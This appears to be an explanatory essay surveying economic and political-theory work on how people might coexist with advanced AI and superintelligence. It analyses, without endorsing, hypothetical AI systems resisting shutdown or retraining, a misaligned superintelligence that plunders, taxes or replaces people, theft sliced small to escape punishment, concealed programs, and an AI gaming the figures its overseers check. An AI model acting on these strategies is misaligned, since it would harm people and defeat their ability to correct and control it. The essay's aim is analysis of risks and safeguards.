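*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making peace more valuable by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights. The proposal doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious, and it doesn't include a right to vote.

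Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Shutdown or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist and might regard routine retraining as an attack. Its resistance gives people another reason to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein describe this situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Suppose each side gets 4 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each side then gains by attacking, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each instead of 4.

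Salib and Goldstein reject several simpler solutions. Punishing AI systems for bad behaviour won't deter them if they expect people to shut them down anyway. A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other can't be enforced, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. A right not to be shut down would benefit AI systems only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more powerful.

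Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it, and each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce. People might offer computing power in return for a cancer cure. Suppose trade is worth 0.5 to each side this year, and each side values every further year's trade 10% less than the year before. All future trade is then worth

0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

Peace is now worth 4 + 5 = 9, so attacking a peaceful partner for 6 no longer pays.

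Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side will stay peaceful only if it believes there is at least a 25% chance that the other will too. The AI also has to expect trade to last. If it will need nothing from people after three years, trade is worth only about 1.4 to it and peace about 5.4, so it does better to attack.

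Salib and Goldstein think trade between people and AI could last longer than many people expect. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do less valuable tasks so that it could spend its own time on more valuable ones. That is plausible while the AI has to respect people's property, but a system that could take their land and energy might gain more by doing so.

Fearon argues that gunslingers can't keep the peace through repeated dealings, because a dead man can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly avoids this objection, because anyone who kills a trading partner loses the future trade even if no one retaliates. But it works only if that trade is worth more than whatever the killer gains.

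AI systems could also use their earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk but expect the incentive for peace to outweigh it. They add that fines could deter systems that own property, because those systems would have something to lose. That fits the market experiment in which penalties reduced collusion between AI-run firms much more reliably than a written ban did.

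However, this proposal conflicts with Goldstein's advice to limit the growth of AI capabilities. A system that can buy computing power will probably increase its chance of winning a war, which gives people a stronger reason to attack it early. A government could let AI systems trade but forbid them to buy more computing power, though trade would then be worth less to them. The proposal is most promising for systems that are useful enough to trade with but weak enough for a court to fine. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence that could ignore the court.

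### Could superintelligences avoid war with each other?

A multipolar world might contain several superintelligences with different goals, and they might be better than governments at avoiding war. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) expects AI to change how well agents can make commitments, modify themselves and predict one another.

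In an example that Clifton takes from Powell, two countries dispute a territory but both trust a war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the first country would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 2 from the fighting itself. The first country can expect 6 − 2 = 4 from a real war, and the second 4 − 2 = 2. If they instead run the simulator once and give the territory to the winner, the first can expect 6 and the second 4. Superintelligences might be able to build a good enough simulator, but they would also need a way to stop the loser from starting a real war.

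Superintelligences might be able to enforce agreements by reading each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and a player who submits anything else gets attacked, so neither gains by cheating. This solves the prisoner's dilemma without a court or repeated dealings. The exact rule is fragile, since a harmless difference of one character would cause a war, but superintelligences could probably test what the other program would do instead of how it was written.

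AI systems might also merge their goals. Suppose one AI wants to build telescopes and another wants to prove theorems. They could design a successor that gives 60% weight to telescopes and 40% to theorems, check it together, and transfer all their resources to it. Governments can't do this, because a treaty leaves both of them in existence with their old interests. After a complete merger, neither original system would be left to break the agreement.

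All of these solutions depend on verification. An AI could show its rival a peaceful program while running a different one on hidden computers, or keep a secret copy of itself after a merger. Reading a program's code may not reveal what it will do. Developers can't yet interpret their own systems by reading the code, and a superintelligence might find a rival of equal ability just as hard to predict. The rivals could build the computers together and inspect each other's factories, but an inspector can't easily prove that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

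Private information would be at least as hard to deal with. There is a good argument that AIs would reveal it voluntarily, but it applies only to facts they can reveal without losing their value. The strongest AI gains by proving its strength, so its rivals will suspect that any AI that stays silent is weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on down to the weakest. A superintelligence with a secret way into its rival's computers couldn't prove it without risking that advantage, just as Japan in 1904 couldn't prove its strength to Russia without giving away its plans. Opening its own code for inspection might also show the rival how to attack it.

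Being better able to make binding commitments could even make war more likely. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. In Clifton's version, if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if both go straight, each loses 10. A driver who throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. With these numbers, committing to go straight is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver has already done so is below 10%. Two superintelligences might each rush to commit to an extreme demand before the other could, and then have to fight.

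Clifton notes that transparency could help or harm. An AI that can watch its rival closely may notice a dangerous commitment in time to prevent it. But transparency also makes such commitments more useful, because a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Human law avoids part of this problem by refusing to enforce some commitments. For example, a blackmailer can't sign a contract that will send him to prison if he fails to carry out his threat.

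Fearon's two causes of war, commitment problems and private information, would still be the right things to look for, even if superintelligences found solutions that governments can't use. Superintelligences would probably solve commitment problems more easily than problems of private information, because an AI can change its own goals but still has reasons to keep secrets. Clifton warns that not all advanced AI systems will behave like rational agents, and those that don't might miss even the deals available in Fearon's model.

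People might not benefit from a peace between superintelligences. The model predicts only that the parties to a deal will do better than they would by fighting, and people might not be among those parties. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves without going to war with each other. Each took land to match what the others gained, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

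## Would a superintelligent ruler have reasons to restrain itself?

A superintelligence that had beaten every rival would not need to bargain, so under the bargaining model, people would get nothing. But that model covers only how existing goods are divided. A ruler that intends to stay in power also cares about next year's harvest, which gives it a reason to keep farmers from starving.

The economist Henry Thompson applies this reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence that wants as many resources as it can get. He works through four situations, each worse for people than the one before, and finds that the AI would often stop short of taking everything. He concludes that it would take everything only if people could not punish it, they could not leave, and it was impatient. Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name, *Some Economics of Artificial Super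 Intelligence* (2025). He thinks people who warn of AI doom have produced too few serious models, though he added that no single paper should count as the final word.

### If people can still punish it

Thompson starts with an AI that is only moderately powerful. It needs zinc, which it can buy from people or steal. Suppose it would gain 10 by buying and 100 by stealing unpunished, but would lose 50 overall if a government punished the theft. People would lose 60 from the theft and 20 from punishing it, so the government would punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. It doesn't need good goals to make this choice. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would also buy its zinc, because the threat of punishment makes buying more profitable than stealing.

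If punishing the AI left people worse off by 80 instead of 20, they would do better to accept the loss, so the AI would steal. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because catching every criminal would cost too much. Punishing an AI will probably do people more harm as they come to depend on it. A government that could switch off an AI only by shutting down the power grid and the hospitals would tolerate a lot of misconduct before doing so.

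The AI could also try salami slicing, which means taking a little at a time so that no single act is worth punishing. If the punisher would lose 20 by punishing it, the AI can take 19 at a time. A human government would eventually notice the pattern and respond to all the thefts together, but *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that regulators who react only after an offence would always lag behind a superintelligent agent.

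### Rulers that compete for subjects

In Thompson's next case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AI systems control other territories, so people can move. If the AI steals everything, it gets 100 this year but only 5 a year from then on, because the people who can leave will take their skills and equipment to a rival. If it skims 30 a year, they stay. After three years, stealing everything is ahead by 110 to 90. After four, skimming is ahead by 120 to 115, and its lead grows by 25 every year after that.

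Thompson calls this a market for theft, because the AI systems compete to take less. Tiebout (1956) introduced the idea of moving as a kind of shopping in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, to explain how American suburbs could find out which public services people wanted without asking them. Families with children move to the suburb with good schools, golfers move to the one with a municipal course, and each town's population shows how well its taxes and services suit people.

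Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that they live on dividends and so don't have to worry about finding work. That last assumption was unrealistic in 1956 but might suit a world where machines do most of the work.

His assumption that towns below their ideal size try to attract residents is harder to keep. Towns do this because more taxpayers make each service cheaper per person. An AI would welcome refugees only if they were worth more to it than the land and energy they used. Thompson's argument requires a rival AI that takes less than the local one, and he suggests that the rival might have little use for zinc or be more benevolent. If all AI systems were equally greedy, there might be no such rival.

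Rulers can also stop people from leaving. East Germany lost millions of citizens to West Germany after 1949, including many doctors and engineers. Its government could have tried to keep them by governing better, but in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. A superintelligence with complete surveillance could guard a border much more easily. Its rivals might even help, since AI systems that all take a share of what people produce would do better if they agreed not to compete for residents.

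### The stationary bandit

Suppose nobody can leave, or one AI controls everything. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a bleak version of this world, which economists call a jungle economy. Agents are ranked by strength, and a stronger one can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. People keep something only if there is a limit to how much the AI can use. If there are 1,000 units of resources and the AI can use only 900, people keep the other 100.

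Thompson's monopolist always wants more, but it leaves people something because what they produce depends on what they keep. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why Chinese villagers in the 1920s preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily every year, to roving bandits, who robbed them and left. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A *stationary bandit* controls a territory and will be back next year, so he gains by keeping other bandits out and by taking only part of the harvest, which gives people a reason to plant again.

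This stake in his subjects' output is his encompassing interest. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf hunting elk. But ranchers keep cattle to sell them, so the comparison is less comforting than it sounds.

The bandit will still tax as heavily as it pays him to. Suppose people would produce 120 units a year without taxes, and cut their output in proportion to the tax rate *t*. The ruler collects

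120*t*(1 − *t*).

A 25% tax and a 75% tax each bring in 22.5 units, because people work much less under the higher one. A 50% tax brings in 30, the most the ruler can get. A ruler who takes half of all output also has a reason to build roads and dams, as long as each extra unit of spending adds more than two units to output, because he gets half of the increase.

Olson expects a democratic majority to choose lower taxes than an autocrat, because its members also earn wages, which suffer when taxes shrink the economy. A superintelligence that lived entirely on what it took from people would have no such income to protect, so it would resemble his autocrat.

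### How much patience does it take?

Whether a monopolist taxes or plunders depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit next year compared with a unit now. An AI with a δ of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 units today and 100 in a year. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the small amount it can still collect each year after it has plundered people. Taxing forever is worth

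*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ).

Plundering now and living off the remains is worth

*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the threshold for δ is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values taxing at 300 and plundering at 145, so it taxes. One with a δ of 0.7 values taxing at 100 and plundering at about 112, so it plunders. The same formula applies when people can flee, with *s* as the income left after they leave.

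Olson uses the ruler's time horizon to explain why subjects might sincerely wish a king long life. A king who expects to lose his throne within the year will seize whatever he can, while one with an heir has more reason to think ahead. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than any king, because it can keep backups and never has to die.

But even an AI that expects to exist forever has a reason to be impatient if it can invest what it seizes. If it can turn one unit into 1.5 within a year by building factories, a unit next year is worth only 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a unit now. With the numbers above, it will then plunder, as it will at any return over about 36% a year. No large human economy has grown that fast, but many people who expect superintelligence also expect very rapid growth, and they can't consistently rely on an AI's patience to protect people during that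 growth.

An insecure ruler also has a short horizon. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.9 thinks a rival or a human rebellion has a 20% chance of removing it each year. Next year's taxes are then worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much to it as this year's, which is below the threshold. People who keep trying to overthrow such a ruler might provoke the plunder they fear, though they might still be right to try if they had a good chance of winning.

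Some safety researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient AI that did gain power would use it more destructively than a patient one. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how well short-sightedness keeps an AI from gaining power.

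A patient AI might limit its own power. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes bound themselves to fixed taxes or fair trials so that their subjects would invest more. Olson doubts such promises from an autocrat because no judge can enforce them. He also finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected property. A superintelligence might be able to prove that it had changed its own goals, but its subjects would have to understand the proof.

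Cowen also objected to Olson's theory itself in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). He doubted that real dictators behave like profit-maximising businesses, citing Stalin and Mao. Both were securely in power when famines, caused largely by their own policies, killed millions of the people whose work supported them. They wanted rapid industrialisation and obedience more than a steady income. Thompson would answer that any goal is easier to reach with more resources. This is reasonable for an AI that wants people's zinc. But an AI whose goals concerned people directly, such as one that wanted them to live in a particular way, would have reasons to treat them well or badly that have nothing to do with tax revenue.

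### Trading on credit

In Thompson's last case, the AI is overwhelmingly strong and has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. This might happen if many AI systems had weak claims to the same people. He argues that people could still protect themselves by producing very little until somebody paid them in advance.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the coast to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone caught them. The villages were unprotected and couldn't move, so a full storehouse made an attack more likely.

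Villagers therefore kept little in store, and the caravans paid them in cloth, tobacco and alcohol for goods they would collect later. A caravan couldn't steal rubber that was still in the forest. The villagers had a reason to deliver, because the traders would come back and take what they could from anyone who hadn't. When one chief failed to repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. Debt also gave the caravans a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from the interior through Angola alone came to nearly $4 million a year.

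In Thompson's version, the AI pays now and gets the zinc later. Let *E* be what the trade is worth to it on delivery, *I* what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β the value it puts on goods that arrive after the delay. It will pay in advance when

β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 20 and *I* is 15, β has to be at least 0.75. A less patient AI would ignore people, who would then be poor but unharmed.

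Leeson's evidence shows that credit protected villagers only when caravans wanted their future work, not something the caravans could seize immediately. Credit agreements rarely appear in travellers' reports from the first half of the nineteenth century, when caravans came largely for slaves. They became common after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and slavery in 1858. Leeson's explanation is that villagers could leave rubber in the forest but could not make themselves disappear.

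Much of what a superintelligence might want, including land, metal ore and sunlight, exists without anyone having to produce it. People can refuse to mine the ore, but that helps them only if the AI can't mine it with its own machines. The caravans, by contrast, needed the villagers' labour and knowledge of the forest.

Each of Thompson's protections also depends on people responding to how the AI treats them, whether by punishing it, leaving, working less or refusing to produce until it pays. *Post-AGI Economies* lists the ability to model and manipulate human preferences among the new features of a superintelligent economy. An AI that could make people happy to work for nothing, which no medieval king could do, would collect far more than 30 units in the tax example, because people would no longer cut their output when it took more.

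### Replacing people with machines

The ruler in Thompson's model can trade, tax or plunder, but it cannot replace its taxpayers. Human elites who no longer needed workers could replace theirs, and a superintelligence probably could too. An invented example, which isn't part of Thompson's model, shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose machines would need the land and energy that people now live on, so the AI can't have both. Replacing people costs 500 units and yields 40 a year, compared with the 30 it collects in tax. If *K* is the cost of replacement and *R* the yearly yield, replacing people is worth

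*R*/(1 − δ) − *K*.

With a δ of 0.9, replacement is worth 400 − 500 = −100 and taxing is worth 300, so the AI keeps its people. With a δ of 0.99, replacement is worth 4,000 − 500 = 3,500 and taxing is worth 3,000, so the AI replaces them.

A more patient ruler therefore has less reason to plunder people but more reason to replace them. A ruler that expects to rule for a very long time will spend 500 units to earn an extra ten a year, but an impatient one won't. In this example, people are safe from both plunder and replacement only if the AI's δ is between about 0.74 and 0.98. Thompson expects superintelligence to be extremely patient, which would put its δ above that range.

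| Value put on next year (δ) | Tax | Plunder | Replace | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 112 | −367 | Plunder |
| 0.90 | 300 | 145 | −100 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 3,500 | Replace |

The safe range shrinks as machines get cheaper. If replacement costs 50 instead of 500, the upper limit falls from 0.98 to 0.8. Below a cost of 38, taxing isn't the best choice at any level of patience. The exact figures apply only to this example, but the pattern is fairly general, because it depends only on machines eventually producing more than people from the same resources. If they never do, so that *R* stays below *T*, a patient AI has good reason to keep its taxpayers.

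Thompson suggests that even an AI that enslaved people would be a rational slave-owner, who would feed and heal them to protect their output. But many eighteenth-century sugar planters in the Caribbean bought new captives because this seemed cheaper than keeping the people they enslaved healthy enough to raise families, and deaths exceeded births. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, replacements became much harder to get, and owners took more interest in the survival of mothers and infants. The price of a replacement had changed far more than what the planters gained from each person's work.

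Olson made a similar point about hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because a captive produced too little beyond what he ate to be worth guarding. A ruler has an encompassing interest only in people who produce a surplus.

Economists disagree about how much human work would matter in an advanced AI economy. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to a paper in which Pascual Restrepo argues that AGI could make economic growth depend on growth in computing power rather than on human labour. If Restrepo is right, a ruler's income would depend less and less on its human subjects.

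Henry Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them by accident, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But if the AI is self-sufficient, people may have nothing to offer that it would accept, however much they are willing to pay.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

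Thompson thinks people would stay useful because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they give up different amounts of other work to make the same thing. Suppose that in an hour an AI can refine 100 kilograms of zinc or do $10,000 worth of engineering, while a person can refine one kilogram or do $1 worth of engineering. A kilogram of zinc then costs the AI $100 in lost engineering and costs the person $1. At any price between $1 and $100 a kilogram, both gain if the person refines zinc and sells it to the AI, which spends its time on engineering.

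This result is correct, and it answers the common claim that people will have nothing to sell once AI is better at everything, but it doesn't determine how much they will earn. Suppose a person needs $5 an hour to live. If zinc sells for $60 a kilogram, she lives very well. If the AI can build a simple robot that refines zinc for $2 a kilogram, it won't pay her more than $2 a kilogram. She still gains by trading, since $2 is more than the $1 she could earn otherwise, but she can't live on it. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of the billionaire and the biscuit in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

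Something similar happened to horses. After the tractor arrived, they could still pull ploughs as well as ever, and farmers would still have used them at some price, but that price was often less than the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about three million in 1960.

Thompson argues that a superintelligence would have better things to do with its computing power than refine zinc. That is a good argument if the AI's attention is scarce. But if it can make more copies of itself whenever it has more energy, the scarce resources are energy and land, which people also use. The world has roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could supply about 20 kilowatts around the clock, enough to run a small rack of AI chips. An AI that had to pay for land would leave a person on it only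 if she, or someone on her behalf, could pay more than the chips would earn.

Comparative advantage also assumes that the parties trade, so it can't explain why an AI that could take the zinc by force would pay even $2 for it.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) also raises doubts about the gains from trade. It models an economy as a network in which money flows between people, weaker AI systems and much more powerful ones. In equilibrium, the weaker parties buy nothing from the powerful ones and so gain nothing from them. Similarly, a village that buys cheap goods from a distant factory will run out of money if the factory buys nothing back. In ordinary trade theory, prices would adjust until the village had something to sell, so the result probably depends heavily on how the model represents who buys from whom. Still, both approaches suggest that superintelligence could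 exist without making most people richer.

### Law among machines

People could also live on property instead of wages, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he admits that most horses couldn't earn their keep after cars arrived, but he thinks people could avoid the same fate with modest savings and secure property rights. If the economy doubled ten times, $1,000 of shares that grew with it would be worth about $1 million. The money might not buy more of everything, because the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy and the machines would also bid for it.

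In *Prefer Law to Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A pensioner choosing a country needs the locals to respect her property, but not to value her skills or share her opinions. He concludes that people should worry less about giving AI systems the right values and more about sharing a system of law with them.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace partly changes her mind about her earlier view that superintelligent machines could ignore human laws. She argues that a strong creature gains by robbing a weak one only if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the victim would have produced with it. This condition is easy to meet if a cheap machine can replace the victim at once, but it describes one AI dealing with one person. A world with many AI systems might be safer, because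 they would need law to protect themselves from each other.

Grace describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. An AI that wants to rob people has to persuade most of the others to break this promise together. Anyone it approaches might report it, so it is more likely to be caught as it seeks more allies. The allies also risk being robbed themselves. If ten AI systems join forces to rob humanity, six of them may later rob the other four. Neither reason for restraint depends on kindness, so both could apply to machines.

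This protection disappears if one AI has a decisive strategic advantage. It also weakens if there is an obvious line where the law's protection could end. If people named Smith were robbed, everyone else would worry about being next, but robbing all humans might not alarm any machine. Grace and Hanson both recommend blurring this line, for example by using the same laws and courts for everyone and giving people and machines many shared interests. That would help, but it is hard to imagine a clearer division than the one between people and superintelligent software. Grace also concedes that compassion may be part of why human majorities don't rob the weak, and there is no society without compassion to compare with ours.

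### Ordinary social science for future minds

Hanson's views on law are part of his broader view that people who understand a new technology in detail should use standard social science to work out its social effects, as engineers use standard physics. In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complains that they usually rely on amateur intuitions instead.

His 2016 book *The Age of Em* tries to do this for one technology. An *em* is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Anyone with enough hardware could train one em to do a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects ems to displace people from most jobs and the economy to double every few weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, called the book "hard social science fiction" and said the Malthusian model was central to it. In that model, population grows until wages fall to the cost of survival.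 The model has been a poor guide to modern human societies, which have grown richer while having fewer children. It fits ems better, because copying one would take minutes and people would keep making copies as long as each could earn more than its hardware cost.

This shows how the conditions a theory depends on can come to hold again. It also suggests why an economist might be useful, because the Malthusian prediction follows from the price of a copy, and an engineer who knew everything about brain scanning could easily miss it.

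Caplan admires the book but thinks it depends on an assumption that Hanson doesn't defend. In Econlib (2016), he objects that the whole analysis treats ems as just as human as biological people. Caplan says that if Hanson were really undecided about this, about half the book would be about the lives of biological humans, rather than roughly 2%. In another Econlib (2016) post, he argues that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory answers this. If buyers chose the most docile people and treated the copies as slaves, he thinks at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

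Paul Musgrave is more sympathetic in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* (2016). He thinks social scientists should give the future far more attention, and notes that universities have departments of history but none of the future. He understands why, because all the evidence about how people and societies behave comes from the past.

Ems would inherit human ambition, loyalty and boredom along with the brain, so existing social science suits them unusually well. Current AI systems learn from human writing but aren't copies of anyone, and a superintelligence might have none of these traits. Hanson's Malthusian argument could still apply to it, since the argument requires only cheap copying and competition for scarce hardware. His predictions about how ems would work, make friends and form groups would not apply, because they assume that ems began as people.

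## Can a superintelligent authority be legitimate and accountable?

A superintelligent ruler might treat people well because it profited from their work. That wouldn't give it a right to rule them, just as a kidnapper who feeds his captives has no right to keep them. Evidence about how rulers behave can't settle who has that right, because the question is normative.

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) distinguishes *authority*, the moral power to give people duties by commanding them, from *legitimacy*, the moral permission to issue commands and enforce them. If a tax law creates no duty to pay, the state lacks authority in that case, and if the state does wrong by jailing people who don't pay, it acts illegitimately. A state could lack both authority and legitimacy even if it had a large army.

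### Comparable minds and six tests

Rost argues that theories of government all take cognitive comparability between ruler and ruled for granted, because each one expects ordinary people to follow a ruler's reasons, notice arbitrary treatment, or judge the ruler's record. People can do these things when the ruler is a clever human, but perhaps not when it is a superintelligence.

To test this, Rost imagines a case favourable to the AI. A superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and sincerely tries to do it. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and have to renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, having first tried them on human institutions. Each test states a necessary condition.

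| Test | Question | Human case | Type of problem for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | In 2016 a Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score in sentencing, but not let it decide | Theoretical |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and punish it? | Central bankers testify to legislators, who can refuse to reappoint them | Technical |
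| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Cincinnatus gave up the Roman dictatorship after 16 days | Technical |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively? | Governments, parliament and courts can block the European Commission | Theoretical |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Twelve national parliaments objected to an EU law on strikes in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it | Institutional |
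| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Governments added layers of financial supervision after the 2008 crisis | Institutional |

Better technology might solve the technical problems, and better rules might solve the institutional ones. Rost thinks the theoretical problems need new political theory.

Even under subsidiarity, the AI could gain power gradually. It might do its first job so well that parliaments give it another. If it exceeded its mandate during an epidemic and saved many lives, governments might approve its actions afterwards. It might then show that compliance with the treaty depends on trade, and trade on taxes, and be given powers over both. Voters might support every step, yet after 20 years their parliaments would have little left to decide. Rost suggests that an independent body could enforce the limits. That body would have to refuse the AI new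 powers even when the AI could show that those powers would make people better off.

Corrigibility is harder. An AI system might accept correction because it wants to, which requires developers to have solved alignment, or because it is physically unable to resist, which nobody has shown how to guarantee. It might also not be clever enough to resist, but then it isn't the superintelligence Rost is asking about. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would choose to stay correctable because it valued people's trust. Cincinnatus had stronger reasons to step down, since he lived among Romans who expected him to and could punish him if he didn't.

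### Three checks that could fail together

Governments let central banks set interest rates because ministers are tempted to create a boom before an election, even though it causes inflation later. The bank is accountable in three ways. It publishes its reasoning (transparency), its governor must defend its decisions before legislators (answerability), and politicians can replace the governor (sanctions).

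One of these checks can be weak while the others work. Before 1994 the US Federal Reserve didn't announce its interest-rate decisions when it made them, so traders had to infer them from the markets. But the chairman testified to Congress twice a year and needed reappointment every four years. Legislators could question him usefully because they had economists on their staff and could see whether prices were rising.

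Rost argues that the three checks would fail together under a superintelligence, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work. Publishing its reasoning would achieve little if nobody could follow it. Legislators could question it, but they couldn't tell a good answer from a clever evasion. They also wouldn't know when to punish it, and it might be able to avoid punishment.

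Some invented numbers show why this matters. If each check misses serious misconduct 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it only 0.2³ = 0.008 of the time, or less than 1%. Now let *c* be the chance that the overseers understand the AI's work well enough for any of the checks to function. All three then miss the misconduct with probability

(1 − *c*) + 0.008*c*.

If *c* is 0.5, this is about 50%. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly change the figure, so a government couldn't solve the problem by setting up more committees.

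But people can punish a government without understanding what went wrong. Voters often throw one out because food has become expensive, without knowing why it did. A parliament could likewise decide in advance to remove the AI if inflation stayed above 4% for two years, whatever explanation it gave. That check needs only accurate price figures and a working off-switch. It is much less useful for a job like preventing wars, where results appear slowly and people disagree about the causes. An AI might also learn to improve the figures without improving people's lives, and Rost adds that the AI could be the only one able to tell the difference.

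### Does knowing best give someone the right to rule?

The simplest case for a superintelligent ruler is that it would make better decisions. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the general form of this argument: political questions have true answers, a small group knows them, and those who know them should rule. Estlund rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*, while many other democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a surgeon who knows exactly what is wrong with a patient normally needs the patient's consent to operate.

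Estlund replaces consent with a weaker requirement, since most people have never consented to their government. He argues that a justification for power has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. Even if the pope knew God's will, he wouldn't be entitled to coerce atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Estlund makes the same point about economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006).

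He still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If democracy were valuable only because it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the result, a government could toss coins instead, which is just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Similarly, democracy has to make better decisions than chance would, but not better ones than the wisest ruler would.

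This objection still applies well to a superintelligent ruler because it already grants that the ruler knows best. Its weak point is that people might run out of reasonable doubts. Nobody can test the pope's connection to God, but people could check an AI's predictions for 50 years. If it were always right about floods, epidemics and recessions, doubting its next forecast might become unreasonable. A perfect record would be much weaker evidence that it weighs liberty against safety correctly, because no later event shows which weighting was correct.

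The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He finds "because I know best" a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us", and thinks Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The charge of circularity has some force, because somebody has to decide which doubts are reasonable, and Estlund admits that drawing this boundary would take work. But the members of a majority change from one vote to the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote Estlund's point that rule by experts would formally and permanently subject some people to others. They argue that this point supports direct democracy better than it supports electing representatives. People under a superintelligence would be in a worse position than voters in either system, because no amount of study would let them join the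 experts.

Caplan also describes a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote, which differs from claiming that experts deserve to rule. Every voter is uninformed compared with a superintelligence, but Brennan's argument would exclude them all on that basis only if the standard of competence rose with the ability of the cleverest candidate. A juror who listens carefully to the evidence is competent even if a machine could have listened better. And even if everyone fell below the standard, it wouldn't follow that the AI should have their votes.

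The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word *guardianship* for rule by an elite of superior knowledge and virtue, and criticised it in *Democracy and its critics* (1989). In an essay drawn from his book on nuclear weapons, Dahl writes that the guardians would need moral knowledge of what is good for the public, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it. Knowing what a bomb does to a city doesn't qualify a nuclear physicist to decide how many deaths a war aim justifies.

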